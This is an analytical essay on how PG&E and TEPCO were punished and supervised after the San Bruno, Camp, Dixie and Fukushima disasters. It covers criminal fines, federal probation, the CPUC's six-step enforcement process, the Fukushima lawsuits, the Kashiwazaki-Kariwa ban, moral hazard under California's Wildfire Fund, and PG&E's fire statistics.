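In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of six felonies over the San Bruno explosion, which killed eight people and injured 58 (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). A company can't go to prison, and the court fined PG&E $3 million, according to The Verge's *PG&E’s criminal probation is ending* (2022). PG&E made about $1.4 billion in profit that year, or $3.8 million a day. The CPUC's penalty for the same explosion was $1.6 billion, more than 500 times the criminal fine.

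On June 16, 2020, the day before Judge Montali announced that he would confirm PG&E's bankruptcy plan, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for the Camp Fire and one count of unlawfully starting a fire. It was fined the maximum, about $3.5 million, or roughly $42,000 per death. That was less than the company's average daily earnings of about $4.5 million in 2017, the last full year before the fire.

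Neither fine was large enough to affect a decision about how much to spend on clearing trees. PG&E's customers had no other utility to switch to, so a conviction could not drive them away either. The San Bruno conviction mattered more for the five years of probation that came with it, which gave a judge some say in how PG&E ran its network.

### Five years of probation

Probation began in January 2017 under Thelton Henderson, the judge who had sentenced PG&E. When he retired that August, the case passed to William Alsup, another judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco. Alsup supervised the company with the help of a court-appointed monitor, and could set conditions and add to them as he learned more. Six days before the term ended, he wrote in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022) that the goal had been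 to rehabilitate PG&E and that he "must acknowledge failure".

By the judge's count, PG&E started at least 31 wildfires while on probation. They burned nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures, and killed 113 people. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* put the deaths at 111. About three-quarters of the deaths were in the Camp Fire.

Alsup traced the fires mainly to trees. California law requires utilities to clear hazardous trees and branches around their lines, and PG&E had neglected this for decades. The backlog was already "staggering" when probation began, and Alsup estimated that PG&E would need at least seven more years to come close to catching up. PG&E blamed climate change, drought and bark beetles. Alsup agreed that these had made the fires worse, but thought they were reasons to clear more trees.

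Alsup thought part of the problem was that PG&E left nearly all its tree inspections to contractors. This saved on salaries and benefits, and it let PG&E argue in court that it had relied on professional arborists. When a fire started, PG&E sometimes had to beg the contractors for their records. The company told Alsup at least a dozen times that it had run out of arborists to hire, so he ordered it to employ and train at least 30 inspectors of its own, and later regretted not requiring more.

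After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed requiring PG&E to switch off lines before a windstorm if it knew that hazardous trees still stood near them. PG&E resisted "mightily", arguing partly that its customers depended on electricity, and he reluctantly urged the shutoffs instead of ordering them. PG&E then started shutting lines off voluntarily. Alsup wrote that none of its distribution lines caused a fire in 2019 despite severe windstorms, although one of its transmission lines started the Kincade Fire. Customers complained about the outages, and PG&E loosened its criteria so that more lines stayed on. In 2020 a tree fell on a live distribution line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people and destroyed 204 structures.

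The 2021 Dixie Fire is Alsup's best evidence that PG&E kept power on when it had no good reason to. At dawn on July 13, PG&E learned that a dam and a road tunnel beside the Feather River had lost power. A tree had fallen on the line that supplied them. Two of the line's three fuses blew, but the third wire stayed live, and current ran through the tree into the ground, slowly heating the tree. PG&E's crew took more than five hours to reach the dam and over four more to reach the tree, partly because of work on a county bridge. By the time they got there at 4:40 p.m., the tree had started what became the second-largest wildfire in California's history.

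The ten-mile line had three customers: the dam and the tunnel, which had already lost power, and the railroad, which used the line for signals and had backup batteries. PG&E could have switched the line off that morning without inconveniencing anyone. It didn't know that a tree was on the line, but it knew that one might be, and its own safety plan recognized the danger. Alsup thought that PG&E preferred to leave power on until it actually knew of a fire or an imminent danger of one.

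Econlib's *Should Companies Be Deeply Obsessed with Helping Customers* objected that Alsup was criticizing PG&E for wanting to give customers what it had promised them and what they valued. This is a fair reply to a judge who favours large shutoffs, since an outage can also kill people. But the objection doesn't defend PG&E in the Dixie case, where no customer gained anything from the live wire.

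Alsup also accused PG&E of refusing to take responsibility until it had to. On the afternoon of the Dixie Fire, a PG&E worker twice radioed his dispatcher that a tree had fallen on the line and started a fire. Nine weeks later he testified that lightning might have started it, though weather records showed clear skies for at least the week before the fire.

By the end of PG&E's probation, Alsup thought the company should be split into at least two, one for the areas with the highest fire danger and one or more for the rest, because smaller companies would be easier to train. He had no power to order this. He also doubted that he could extend the probation, since the closest precedent treated five years as the maximum. At a hearing on January 3, 2022, he invited federal prosecutors to ask for an extension anyway, and they declined, ABC10 reported. The probation ended on January 25.

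It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to probation itself. Alsup began supervising a company that had neglected its trees for decades, and some of the fires would have happened under any judge. But he could have required more inspectors and ordered the shutoffs a year or more before PG&E adopted them. He did not use all of his legal power over PG&E, partly because the company argued that people needed the electricity.

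When probation ended, PG&E still faced 33 criminal counts over the Kincade Fire and manslaughter charges over the Zogg Fire. Neither case led to a third conviction. PG&E settled with local prosecutors over the Kincade and Dixie fires in 2022 for about $55 million, and over the Zogg Fire in 2023 for $50 million, each more than ten times the Camp Fire fine.

### The CPUC's six steps

By then, the CPUC had created its own system of escalating control as a condition of approving PG&E's bankruptcy plan. The table summarizes the rules in the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process*.

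| Step | What can trigger it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra reporting | PG&E has no approved wildfire plan, breaks reporting rules, makes too little progress on safety targets or investments, or breaches the conditions for leaving bankruptcy | PG&E submits a correction plan within 20 days, and CPUC staff track its progress |
| 2. Oversight of management | PG&E fails to carry out its Step 1 plan, misses reliability standards, or hides a systemic safety problem; or an incident destroys at least 1,000 homes or businesses, apparently because PG&E broke rules or managed imprudently | CPUC staff inspect more often and audit safety spending, and PG&E's chief risk officer reports to the commissioners in person every quarter |
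| 3. Outside monitor | PG&E fails to carry out its Step 2 plan, or has no state safety certificate | A monitor works out a new plan with managers, certifies it and oversees it |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | PG&E fails to carry out its Step 3 plan, performs badly on safety for a long period, or goes three years without a safety certificate; the CPUC finds repeated violations, gross negligence or serious lawbreaking that endangers the public; an incident destroys at least 1,000 buildings through wilful misconduct or repeated serious violations; or the CPUC acts on a finding by the Wildfire Fund's administrator that PG&E consciously disregarded people's safety | PG&E hires an officer from a third party's list, who takes full charge of the correction plan |
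| 5. Receiver | PG&E fails to carry out its Step 4 plan | The CPUC asks a court to appoint a receiver, who runs the business but can't sell it |
| 6. Licence review | A receiver with at least nine months in the job decides that receivership won't restore safe service; a court refuses to appoint one, or the law doesn't allow it; or PG&E hasn't fixed the problem within 18 months | The CPUC can add conditions to PG&E's licence or revoke it |

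PG&E would normally go through the steps in order, although the CPUC can place it directly in a higher one if the relevant trigger occurs. The company can leave the process at any step by correcting the problem. This makes sense if the aim is a safer company, but it also means that PG&E would have to fail many times before the CPUC considered taking its licence.

The triggers for a single disaster depend on the number of buildings it destroys, so a fire or explosion that killed people but destroyed fewer than 1,000 buildings would not by itself put PG&E in Step 2. The San Bruno explosion, which destroyed 38 homes, and the Zogg Fire would both have fallen far short. The CPUC could still have moved PG&E to Step 4 after either disaster, but it would first have had to establish something like gross negligence in a formal proceeding.

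The CPUC has used only Step 1, according to its page *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. In November 2020 its president, Marybel Batjer, told PG&E that staff were looking into an apparent pattern of poor work on trees and equipment. The commissioners put PG&E in Step 1 on April 15, 2021, because the company had not given enough priority in 2020 to clearing trees around its most dangerous lines. PG&E submitted a correction plan in May and reported on it every 90 days.

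The Dixie Fire started three months after PG&E entered Step 1. On August 18, Batjer wrote to PG&E again, this time about whether staff should recommend moving the company to a higher step. PG&E had also notified the CPUC that spring of missed inspections at hydroelectric substations and missed targets for tree clearing. The CPUC kept PG&E in Step 1 and released it from the process on December 1, 2022, less than 20 months after it entered, once it had completed the required corrections.

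The safety certificate is also a weak trigger. According to Dalton, PG&E received one around the time its probation ended because it had met the legal requirements. Those requirements evidently did not exclude a company that a federal judge had just called "a continuing menace to California".

### The safety monitor

The monitor's oversight of PG&E ended when Alsup's did. In his last report, from November 2021, the monitor raised alarms about PG&E's efforts to prevent wildfires, according to KQED. PG&E and the monitor each filed a critique of the other's report.

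The CPUC had already arranged for a successor. In August 2021 it set out the duties of an Independent Safety Monitor, which the bankruptcy decision had called for. RCRC, which represents rural counties in California, described the new monitor as "functionally equivalent" to the federal one. The monitor's job covers PG&E's gas and electric operations, including its record-keeping, training, risk management and safety programmes.

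The two monitors may do similar work but report to different authorities. The federal monitor advised Judge Alsup, who could turn a finding into a condition of probation, as he did with the 30 inspectors. The CPUC's monitor advises a regulator that also sets PG&E's prices and has to keep it able to borrow. The CPUC could give the monitor more authority by moving PG&E to Step 3, where the monitor would have to certify PG&E's correction plan. Otherwise, the monitor can report a problem to the CPUC but can't make PG&E fix it.

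### The trial of TEPCO's executives

Japan's criminal law does not hold companies liable for causing death by negligence, so only individuals could be prosecuted over Fukushima. In June 2012, 1,324 residents of the prefecture asked prosecutors to charge 33 TEPCO executives and government officials. Fifteen months later the prosecutors refused because they saw little chance of a conviction. Japanese prosecutors rarely bring a case they might lose, and they win nearly all of those they bring, according to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (2020).

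The residents got their trial through a Prosecution Review Commission, a panel of 11 citizens chosen at random from the electoral rolls. If eight members vote for a charge, prosecutors have to reconsider. If the prosecutors still refuse, and eight members vote for a charge again, a court appoints private lawyers to prosecute. Two panels reviewed the case, and the court-appointed lawyers charged TEPCO's former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, with criminal negligence.

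The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. In March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the final appeal, which made the acquittals of the other two men permanent.

Convictions were always unlikely. Since the panels gained the power to force a prosecution in 2009, court-appointed lawyers had prosecuted 13 people in nine such cases and won convictions against two. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* still defends the prosecution because it brought out facts that had been unknown or that TEPCO had denied. That was a benefit, but an inquiry with the power to demand documents might have achieved it without putting three men on trial for years.

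### The lawsuits over Fukushima

TEPCO's shareholders came closer to punishing its managers. They sued directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident. This was about eight times TEPCO's net assets in March 2011, and the four could have paid only a tiny part of it. On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award because it thought the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

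Evacuees sued both TEPCO and the state. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. Lower courts have since followed that ruling, reasoning that there was a substantial possibility the accident would have happened even if the government had used its powers over TEPCO. On January 22, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits, leaving in place high court rulings that only TEPCO had to pay.

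A group of 176 people who had moved from Fukushima to Hokkaido settled with TEPCO at the Sapporo High Court on August 18, 2026, and withdrew their claims against the government, according to Jiji Press' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO*. TEPCO apologized for the irreparable damage they had suffered. Neither side disclosed the settlement amount. Seiichi Nakate, who led the plaintiffs, said in The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) that the settlement was far from enough but that "we cannot endure any more exhaustion".

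Other plaintiffs have continued to sue TEPCO, with modest results. On September 2, 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered the company to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*. The 221 had sought 2.9 billion yen, so the court awarded about 3 percent of the claim, an average of roughly 870,000 yen for each plaintiff who won. Xinhua's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs said they would appeal, and that dozens of similar lawsuits have involved more than 12,000 plaintiffs.

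In October the Sendai High Court ruled in a case involving residents of the Tsushima district of Namie, a town near the plant. *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports that TEPCO was again ordered to pay compensation. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes that May.

The courts have therefore made TEPCO pay without finding any executive, or the state, to blame. Both inquiries had concluded that TEPCO and its regulator prepared badly, but to assign blame a court must find that a particular person could have foreseen the danger, or that a particular order would have prevented the accident. Because TEPCO is strictly liable under the 1961 Act, evacuees don't have to prove negligence. But this also lets a court award them damages without deciding whether TEPCO was negligent, and many of them wanted a ruling on that.

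Damages don't punish TEPCO much either, because state grants cover its compensation and other power companies help to repay them.

### The ban on running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

A ban by the nuclear regulator probably cost TEPCO more than any court ruling has. In April 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant it most wanted to restart. A worker had used a colleague's ID card to enter the central control room, and some of the equipment protecting nuclear material from intruders had malfunctioned. The ban kept TEPCO from loading fuel into the plant's reactors, so it couldn't run them.

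The NRA lifted the ban on December 27, 2023, after a long additional inspection. It kept a closer watch on three things, including surveillance in bad weather, until May 21, 2025, when it decided that TEPCO had made them part of its daily routine. On June 12, 22 days later, it emerged that staff at TEPCO's headquarters and the plant had been mishandling secret information about the plant's security. Another case followed in October. In March 2026 the NRA moved the plant to a stricter inspection category and ordered additional inspections. The Japanese government's *令和７年度 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会の報告書を受けて講じた措置* (2026), a yearly report to parliament on its response to the parliamentary inquiry, gives these dates.

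The ban lasted about two years and eight months. One reactor at the plant adds about 100 billion yen a year to TEPCO's earnings, so the ban could have cost up to 270 billion yen per reactor. The real cost was probably lower, because TEPCO also needed local consent and didn't restart a reactor until 2026. Even a tenth of 270 billion yen would be dozens of times PG&E's two criminal fines combined.

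The NRA could do this partly because it is more independent than the agency it replaced, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The prime minister appoints the NRA's commissioners with the approval of both houses of parliament. They meet in public, and at least two staff members must attend any meeting with a company they regulate.

### The Japanese state as owner and regulator

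The state had controlled TEPCO for almost nine years when the NRA imposed the ban. State ownership did not prevent the security failures that led to the ban or the mishandling of secrets in 2025. The state could choose the directors, but they worked in Tokyo and did not carry out ID checks at the plant, on the other side of the country.

Most of the state's control over TEPCO comes from legislation rather than from its shares. The 2011 Act lets the minister reject TEPCO's business plan. A 2017 law requires TEPCO to set aside money for dismantling the reactors, and the government approves the amount and the timing of any withdrawals. The NRA can stop a reactor regardless of who owns it. If the state sold its shares, it would keep all of these powers, at least until it got its money back.

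Ownership lets the state replace managers without proving that they did anything wrong. The CPUC can install a chief restructuring officer at PG&E only after one of the triggers in its rules occurs, and several of them require a formal finding that PG&E could contest. The Facilitation Corporation has enough votes to replace TEPCO's board whenever it thinks other directors would do better. This is useful when a company is badly run but hasn't broken any rule that anyone can identify.

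The drawback is that the state now makes money from decisions it also regulates. If TEPCO's shares are valued at ten times its annual profit, one restart could raise the value of the state's stake by nearly 700 billion yen, and the state is counting on such gains to pay for decontamination. A restart could also let TEPCO pay larger special contributions, so the state would recover its grants sooner. Every month that the NRA kept the plant closed therefore cost the government money.

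The evidence so far suggests that the state's financial interest in TEPCO hasn't corrupted the NRA's decisions. The NRA closed the plant and ordered more inspections after the restart. But the government that appoints its commissioners also approves business plans that count on restarts. A future government could appoint commissioners more sympathetic to TEPCO without telling them what to decide.

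California owns no shares in PG&E, but it had a similar conflict until December 2023, while the Fire Victim Trust held PG&E shares. Harsher enforcement after the Dixie Fire could have lowered what fire victims received. There is no sign that the commissioners left PG&E in Step 1 for this reason, but they would still have had to consider that seriously threatening PG&E's licence would also put at risk the compensation of people in Paradise whose homes the company had burned.

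### Whether anyone believes the threat to revoke a licence

The threat of revoking PG&E's licence can deter its managers only if they think the CPUC might do it, and they have good reasons to doubt that. Buying the network would be slow and expensive, and would make the state responsible for the next fire. Even after the Dixie Fire, the CPUC never went beyond its mildest enforcement step.

Revocation might not even cost shareholders much. Under SB 350, Golden State Energy would have to pay fair compensation for the network. Suppose skipping some inspections saves PG&E $100 million, and a forced sale would leave its shareholders $2 billion worse off after compensation. If managers care only about shareholders, the threat deters them only when they think that skipping the inspections raises the chance of a forced sale by more than 5 percentage points:

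expected loss = 5% × $2 billion = $100 million

A CPUC that has never used Step 2 can't easily persuade them that the chance is that high. The managers would have more to fear, because they could lose their jobs, but the CPUC could bring that about through Step 4 while leaving the licence in place.

A state can dismiss an indispensable company's managers, install a monitor or close a plant while the electricity stays on, which is the main reply to the argument that nobody can discipline such a company. TEPCO's directors all resigned in 2012 under a government-approved plan, and PG&E replaced much of its board in 2020. Neither change affected supply. Because the state gives up so little by using these measures, managers have reason to believe it will use them.

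The reply is right about what states can do, but control was harder than it suggests. New directors take over the same power lines and the same backlog of trees to trim. A monitor's reports are useful only if somebody acts on them, and federal prosecutors declined to ask for more probation after Alsup's monitor had raised the alarm. The need for electricity also protected PG&E from other measures besides the loss of its licence. Alsup could have ordered power shutoffs without changing the company's ownership, but he didn't when PG&E told him that customers needed their power.

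The NRA had an easier decision because Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had produced no power since 2012. Japan had already replaced its output with imported fuel, so the ban didn't cut off anyone's electricity. The CPUC can't close PG&E's whole network, but parts of it are just as easy to do without. PG&E left the line that started the Camp Fire switched off for about a year, and nobody needed the line beside the Feather River on the morning of the Dixie Fire. A regulator could credibly threaten to keep such lines off until PG&E had cleared the trees.

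## Moral hazard: whether survival weakened the incentive to be safe

A company that expects to survive its disasters may do less to prevent them. This is a case of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will bear part of it. The term comes from insurance, where a shopkeeper fully insured against theft has less reason to buy a good lock. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concluded that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise.

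A firm can have too little reason to be careful even if nobody will rescue it. It can't lose more than its assets, so its owners can ignore any part of a possible loss beyond that. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models accidents caused by people and firms that can't fully pay for the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also credit Summers (1983) and Landes and Posner (1984) with early analyses of the problem.

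A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects someone else to cover its losses. The economist János Kornai developed the idea in works from 1978, 1980 and 1986 to explain how socialist economies behaved, according to the Hungarian version of *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), by Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland. State-owned enterprises in those economies never shut down, however much they lost, so they barely responded to prices, as Roland explains in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021).

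Maskin and Xu, in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, treat this as a commitment problem. A government wants firms to believe that it will let them fail, but once a firm is failing, rescuing it may look better than letting it fail. Japan had hardly tried to convince nuclear operators that it would let them fail, since its 1961 Act already provided for state aid after a large accident.

### What a rescue adds to limited liability

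Suppose a firm worth 10 faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that causes a loss of 50, and can remove the risk by spending 0.3 a year. The expected loss is 0.5 a year, so the spending benefits society. Whether it benefits the owners depends on how much they would lose in an accident.

| Rule | Owners' loss in an accident | Owners' expected loss per year | Do they spend 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
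| Full liability, with owners paying the whole loss | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Limited liability and no rescue | 10 | 0.1 | No |
| A rescue that leaves owners half their stake | 5 | 0.05 | No |

The rescue doesn't change this decision, because limited liability already makes the precaution a bad deal for the owners. A rescue would matter only for precautions costing between 0.05 and 0.1 a year, whereas limited liability discourages all those costing between 0.1 and 0.5.

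A rescue matters more when the firm is large compared with the loss. If the firm were worth 40, its owners would expect to lose 0.4 a year without a rescue, so they would pay the 0.3 for safety. If they expected a rescue to leave them half their stake, their expected loss would fall to 0.2, and they wouldn't pay.

TEPCO was more like the firm worth 10. Its net assets at the end of 2010 were 2.6 trillion yen, less than a quarter of the compensation it has paid since. PG&E was more like the firm worth 40, because its assets exceeded its liabilities by about $20 billion on paper when it filed for bankruptcy, and it settled the fire claims for $25.5 billion. The prospect of a rescue could therefore have weakened PG&E's incentives more than TEPCO's.

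The example also assumes that owners pay for precautions, but at a regulated utility they often don't. If the regulator lets the company charge customers the 0.3, its owners gain from the precaution even with only 0.05 at stake. If the precaution is a capital investment, they earn a return on it too. Such a company might spend too much on safety overall while neglecting cheap measures that earn its owners nothing.

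### When shareholders must repay the Wildfire Fund

The 2019 law that created the Wildfire Fund, AB 1054, helps determine how much a fire costs PG&E's shareholders. The fund can pay eligible claims above the first $1 billion in a year, according to PG&E's annual report for 2024. The CPUC then decides whether the company behaved as a reasonable utility would have in similar circumstances. PG&E must repay the fund only if it didn't, and only up to a cap, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund*. The cap doesn't apply if the company consciously or wilfully disregarded other people's safety, or if it had no valid safety certificate.

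The CPUC must also presume that a company with a certificate acted reasonably unless another party raises a serious doubt. The company then has to dispel that doubt and prove that its conduct was reasonable, according to the bill's summary (California Legislature, 2019).

To get a certificate, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan, a board committee with safety experience, and an executive pay plan approved by the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety. It must also agree to carry out the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment. These conditions concern plans and management, not how many fires the company starts. California's investor-owned utilities have all held certificates continuously since July 2019, according to the CPUC's *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026). PG&E therefore had one when its lines started the Zogg and Dixie fires.

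Suppose a fire causes $10 billion of damage, the company has no insurance, and the cap is $3 billion (an invented figure).

| The CPUC's finding | Cost to shareholders | Cost to shareholders of another $1 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| The company acted reasonably | Nothing, because customers can also be charged for the first $1 billion | Nothing |
| It acted unreasonably but had a certificate | $4 billion | Nothing |
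| It wilfully disregarded safety, or had no certificate | $10 billion | $1 billion |

The duty to repay gives shareholders an incentive to be safe. The threat of losing the certificate does too, though the incentive is mostly to meet the certificate's conditions. The presumption of reasonable conduct weakens the incentive to be safe, because it makes a finding against the company less likely. The cap also weakens it, because a company that has reached the cap pays no more if the fire does further damage.

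If a careless company has a 1 percent chance of such a fire each year, and the CPUC would find against it half the time, its shareholders' expected loss is

1% × 50% × $4 billion = $20 million a year

The expected damage is $100 million a year, of which shareholders bear $20 million. They can reduce their share by preventing fires or, perhaps more cheaply, by keeping records that would persuade the CPUC they had been careful.

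The Los Angeles Times' *How Sacramento shifted billions of dollars in future wildfire costs to consumers* (2019) objected that the law had changed a standard that had protected customers for more than a century. The CPUC now has nearly the opposite worry, arguing that the risk of paying billions even after acting prudently encourages utilities to prevent every possible ignition, "even at extraordinary cost". Between 2019 and 2024, the commission authorized utilities to collect about $40 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and liability.

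Both complaints can be right, because customers pay for most precautions while the law limits what shareholders can lose in a fire. AB 1054 addressed part of this problem by requiring the three big utilities to invest $5 billion in wildfire safety without earning a return on equity, according to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating utility companies*. Utilities can hardly buy liability insurance any more, so the state also has to do the monitoring that Shavell's argument leaves to insurers.

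### PG&E's fires before and after 2020

PG&E reports every fire its equipment starts if the fire spreads more than a metre and burns something other than the company's own property. The table shows the yearly rate of these fires for local distribution lines in areas with a high fire threat, from PG&E's *Safety and Operational Metrics Report* (2026).

| Year | Fires started per 1,000 miles of line | Events |
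|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.07 | Butte Fire |
| 2016 | 4.47 | San Bruno conviction |
| 2017 | 7.40 | Redwood and Atlas fires |
| 2018 | 5.78 | Camp Fire |
| 2019 | 4.39 | Bankruptcy filing, first large shutoffs, Kincade Fire |
| 2020 | 5.34 | Exit from bankruptcy, Zogg Fire |
| 2021 | 5.07 | Dixie Fire, trial of fast-trip settings |
| 2022 | 3.32 | Fast-trip settings on all these lines |
| 2023 | 2.27 | |
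| 2024 | 3.62 | |
| 2025 | 2.15 | |

The rate averaged 5.4 from 2015 to 2019, 5.2 in 2020 and 2021, and 2.8 from 2022 to 2025. By this measure, PG&E doesn't seem to have become more careless after its rescue, but it didn't become noticeably safer until 2022.

Weather explains some of the changes from year to year. PG&E's rate rose by 59 percent in 2024. That year, fires started by Southern California Edison's equipment in high-threat areas rose from 19 to 35, which the company blamed partly on dry, windy conditions, Insurance Journal reported. The 2025 fire season started early, but the weather after that was fairly mild.

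The drop in fires in 2025 was also a limited improvement, because most of it was in fires that were unlikely to spread. PG&E's distribution lines started 53 fires in high-threat areas, down from an average of 77 over the previous three years. But 34 of them started when the company rated the fire danger as serious, almost the same as the earlier average of 35. From 2018 to 2020, fires that started in such conditions accounted for every death and every fire of more than 100 acres.

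Counts of fires are also a poor measure of the risk of disasters that bankrupt a utility. Only 4.5 percent of the fires that PG&E's equipment started between 2015 and 2023 grew beyond 10 acres, and the table leaves out transmission lines, where the fire that destroyed Paradise began. PG&E's fires burned 23,956 structures during its probation, more than 18,000 of them in that one fire. The Zogg and Dixie fires both came after PG&E left bankruptcy.

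PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts 4 fires of at least 10 acres in high-threat areas in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 1 in 2025, and reports no catastrophic fires in 2025. But a company with a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic fire each year would still go nine years out of ten without one.

Shareholders bear more of the cost of the Kincade Fire than they would of a later fire. Because the Kincade Fire started before PG&E left bankruptcy, the Wildfire Fund can cover no more than 40 percent of the allowed claims. PG&E had paid $1.287 billion on those claims by the end of 2025, according to a company filing.

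PG&E's own targets don't put much pressure on it either. Its target for both 2026 and 2030 is 70 to 128 fires from distribution lines in high-threat areas. It could start more than twice as many of these fires as in 2025 and still meet that target. The CPUC can use these targets to decide whether to place PG&E in its six-step enforcement process.

### Fast-trip settings and buried lines

Fast-trip settings make a power line's protective equipment more sensitive on dangerous days, so it cuts the power within a tenth of a second if a branch touches the line. PG&E tried them on about half of its high-threat lines in 2021 and extended them to the rest in 2022.

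Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, tried to separate the effects of PG&E's efforts from those of the weather. They trained a statistical model on PG&E's fires from 2015 to 2019, before most of the company's prevention programmes began. The model used weather, terrain and circuit characteristics to estimate the chance that a circuit would start a fire on a given day. They then compared circuits and days with similar estimated risks but different precautions.

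They found that fast-trip settings reduced fires from vegetation by 82 percent on high-risk days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 67 to 90 percent. Clearing trees further back from the lines reduced these fires by 48 percent, but the interval was very wide, from 3 to 73 percent. Without PG&E's precautions, high-threat areas would have had 4.5 times as many such fires in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings accounted for about 80 percent of the reduction.

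The tree-clearing estimate was possible partly because PG&E had run the programme badly. It had not sent crews to its most dangerous circuits first, so the researchers could compare circuits that got the extra clearing with equally dangerous ones that didn't. The fast-trip estimate is a little less certain because every high-threat circuit had the settings by 2022. The researchers had to compare days with the settings to similar days in earlier years, so other changes at PG&E could explain some of the effect.

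Fast-trip settings are cheap for the company, but they cause outages for customers. In 2025 the average interruption on these circuits lasted 137 minutes. Burying a line prevents nearly all fires from vegetation without adding such outages, but it cost $4.3 million a mile in 2020, and PG&E hoped to reduce that to $2.8 million by 2026. The company plans to bury 10,000 miles, which could cost customers up to $60 billion. It buried 334 miles in 2025 and would need about 30 years to finish at that pace.

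Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs could reduce risk as much as PG&E once expected the burial plan to, while burying few or no lines, for about $30 billion less. They warn that utilities have a financial reason to prefer the expensive option. At a 7.5 percent return, a mile of buried line costing $2.8 million brings in about $210,000 for lenders and shareholders in its first year, while a new setting on an existing device brings in almost nothing.

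PG&E's behaviour only partly fits that explanation. It quickly adopted the cheap measure, fast-trip settings. There is also a safety reason to bury lines, because those settings leave about 18 percent of the risk in place, and the researchers found burial more cost-effective than extra tree clearing. PG&E attributes the recent fall in fires mainly to shutoffs and fast-trip settings, but it continues to bury lines.

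The records of PG&E and TEPCO don't show what either company would have done without a rescue. California changed the rules on liability, inspections and executive pay at about the time it helped PG&E survive, so nobody can isolate the effect of survival. Edison is a poor comparison because it belongs to the same fund. PG&E's neglect of tree trimming began decades before AB 1054. Even before that law, its managers might have expected a rescue because the company had already survived one bankruptcy, but ordinary cost-cutting would explain the neglect just as well.

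### TEPCO's record since 2012

TEPCO has no yearly count of failures comparable to the count of PG&E's fires. Its reactors produced no power from 2012 until one restarted in 2026, so there was little chance of another meltdown in a running reactor. The evidence comes mostly from the regulator's findings at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where the security lapses behind the ban and the later mishandling of secret information both came to light while the state controlled the company.

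These failures are hard to blame on the rescue. A worker who borrows a colleague's ID card probably doesn't do it because the state would save the shareholders. TEPCO's failure to prepare for a total blackout came before the rescue. The company could have expected some aid under the 1961 Act, but the "myth of safety" that the government inquiry described is a simpler explanation for that failure.

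Such a belief can make any rule about who pays ineffective. If the managers in the earlier example think the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, even full liability gives an expected loss of only 0.005 a year, so they won't spend 0.3 to avoid it. Making TEPCO's shareholders pay more would have done little unless it had also made managers take the tsunami estimates seriously.

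The rescue shields TEPCO from losses in one way that could affect safety. The Facilitation Corporation sets the special contribution each year according to what TEPCO can afford. If a safety lapse closes a reactor and costs TEPCO 100 billion yen, and the Corporation then cuts the contribution by 30 billion, TEPCO loses only 70 billion. The other nuclear operators may eventually have to cover the difference. The Board of Audit wants the Corporation to explain the years in which it asks for no contribution, and outsiders could then at least see whether it is offsetting losses from safety lapses.

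## Bargaining power after the rescue

PG&E can put pressure on the state through how fast it builds, which it decides within what the CPUC approves. It can point out that lenders charge more when the law exposes a utility to huge fire claims, and that customers pay the extra interest through their bills. It can also remind lawmakers that fire victims would rank behind secured lenders if it went bankrupt again. Cutting off a city's power to win a vote would be riskier, because PG&E has a legal duty to serve its customers and its critics would gain their strongest argument yet for taking its licence.

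Lenders set the interest PG&E pays, so its managers can warn of higher borrowing costs without intending to bring them about. But the managers themselves decide whether to slow investment. They might do so because borrowing has become expensive or because they want lawmakers' attention, and the announcement would look the same either way. The motive matters to the state because refusing the company's request would prolong delays caused by expensive borrowing but might end delays meant to get lawmakers' attention.

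### The $18 billion addition of 2025

The Eaton Fire near Los Angeles killed 19 people in January 2025 and destroyed thousands of homes. Investigators traced it to a transmission line that Southern California Edison had not used since 1971. Damage estimates run to tens of billions of dollars, enough to threaten the original $21 billion Wildfire Fund. Edison's share price fell, and the state's three big investor-owned utilities began lobbying for more protection.

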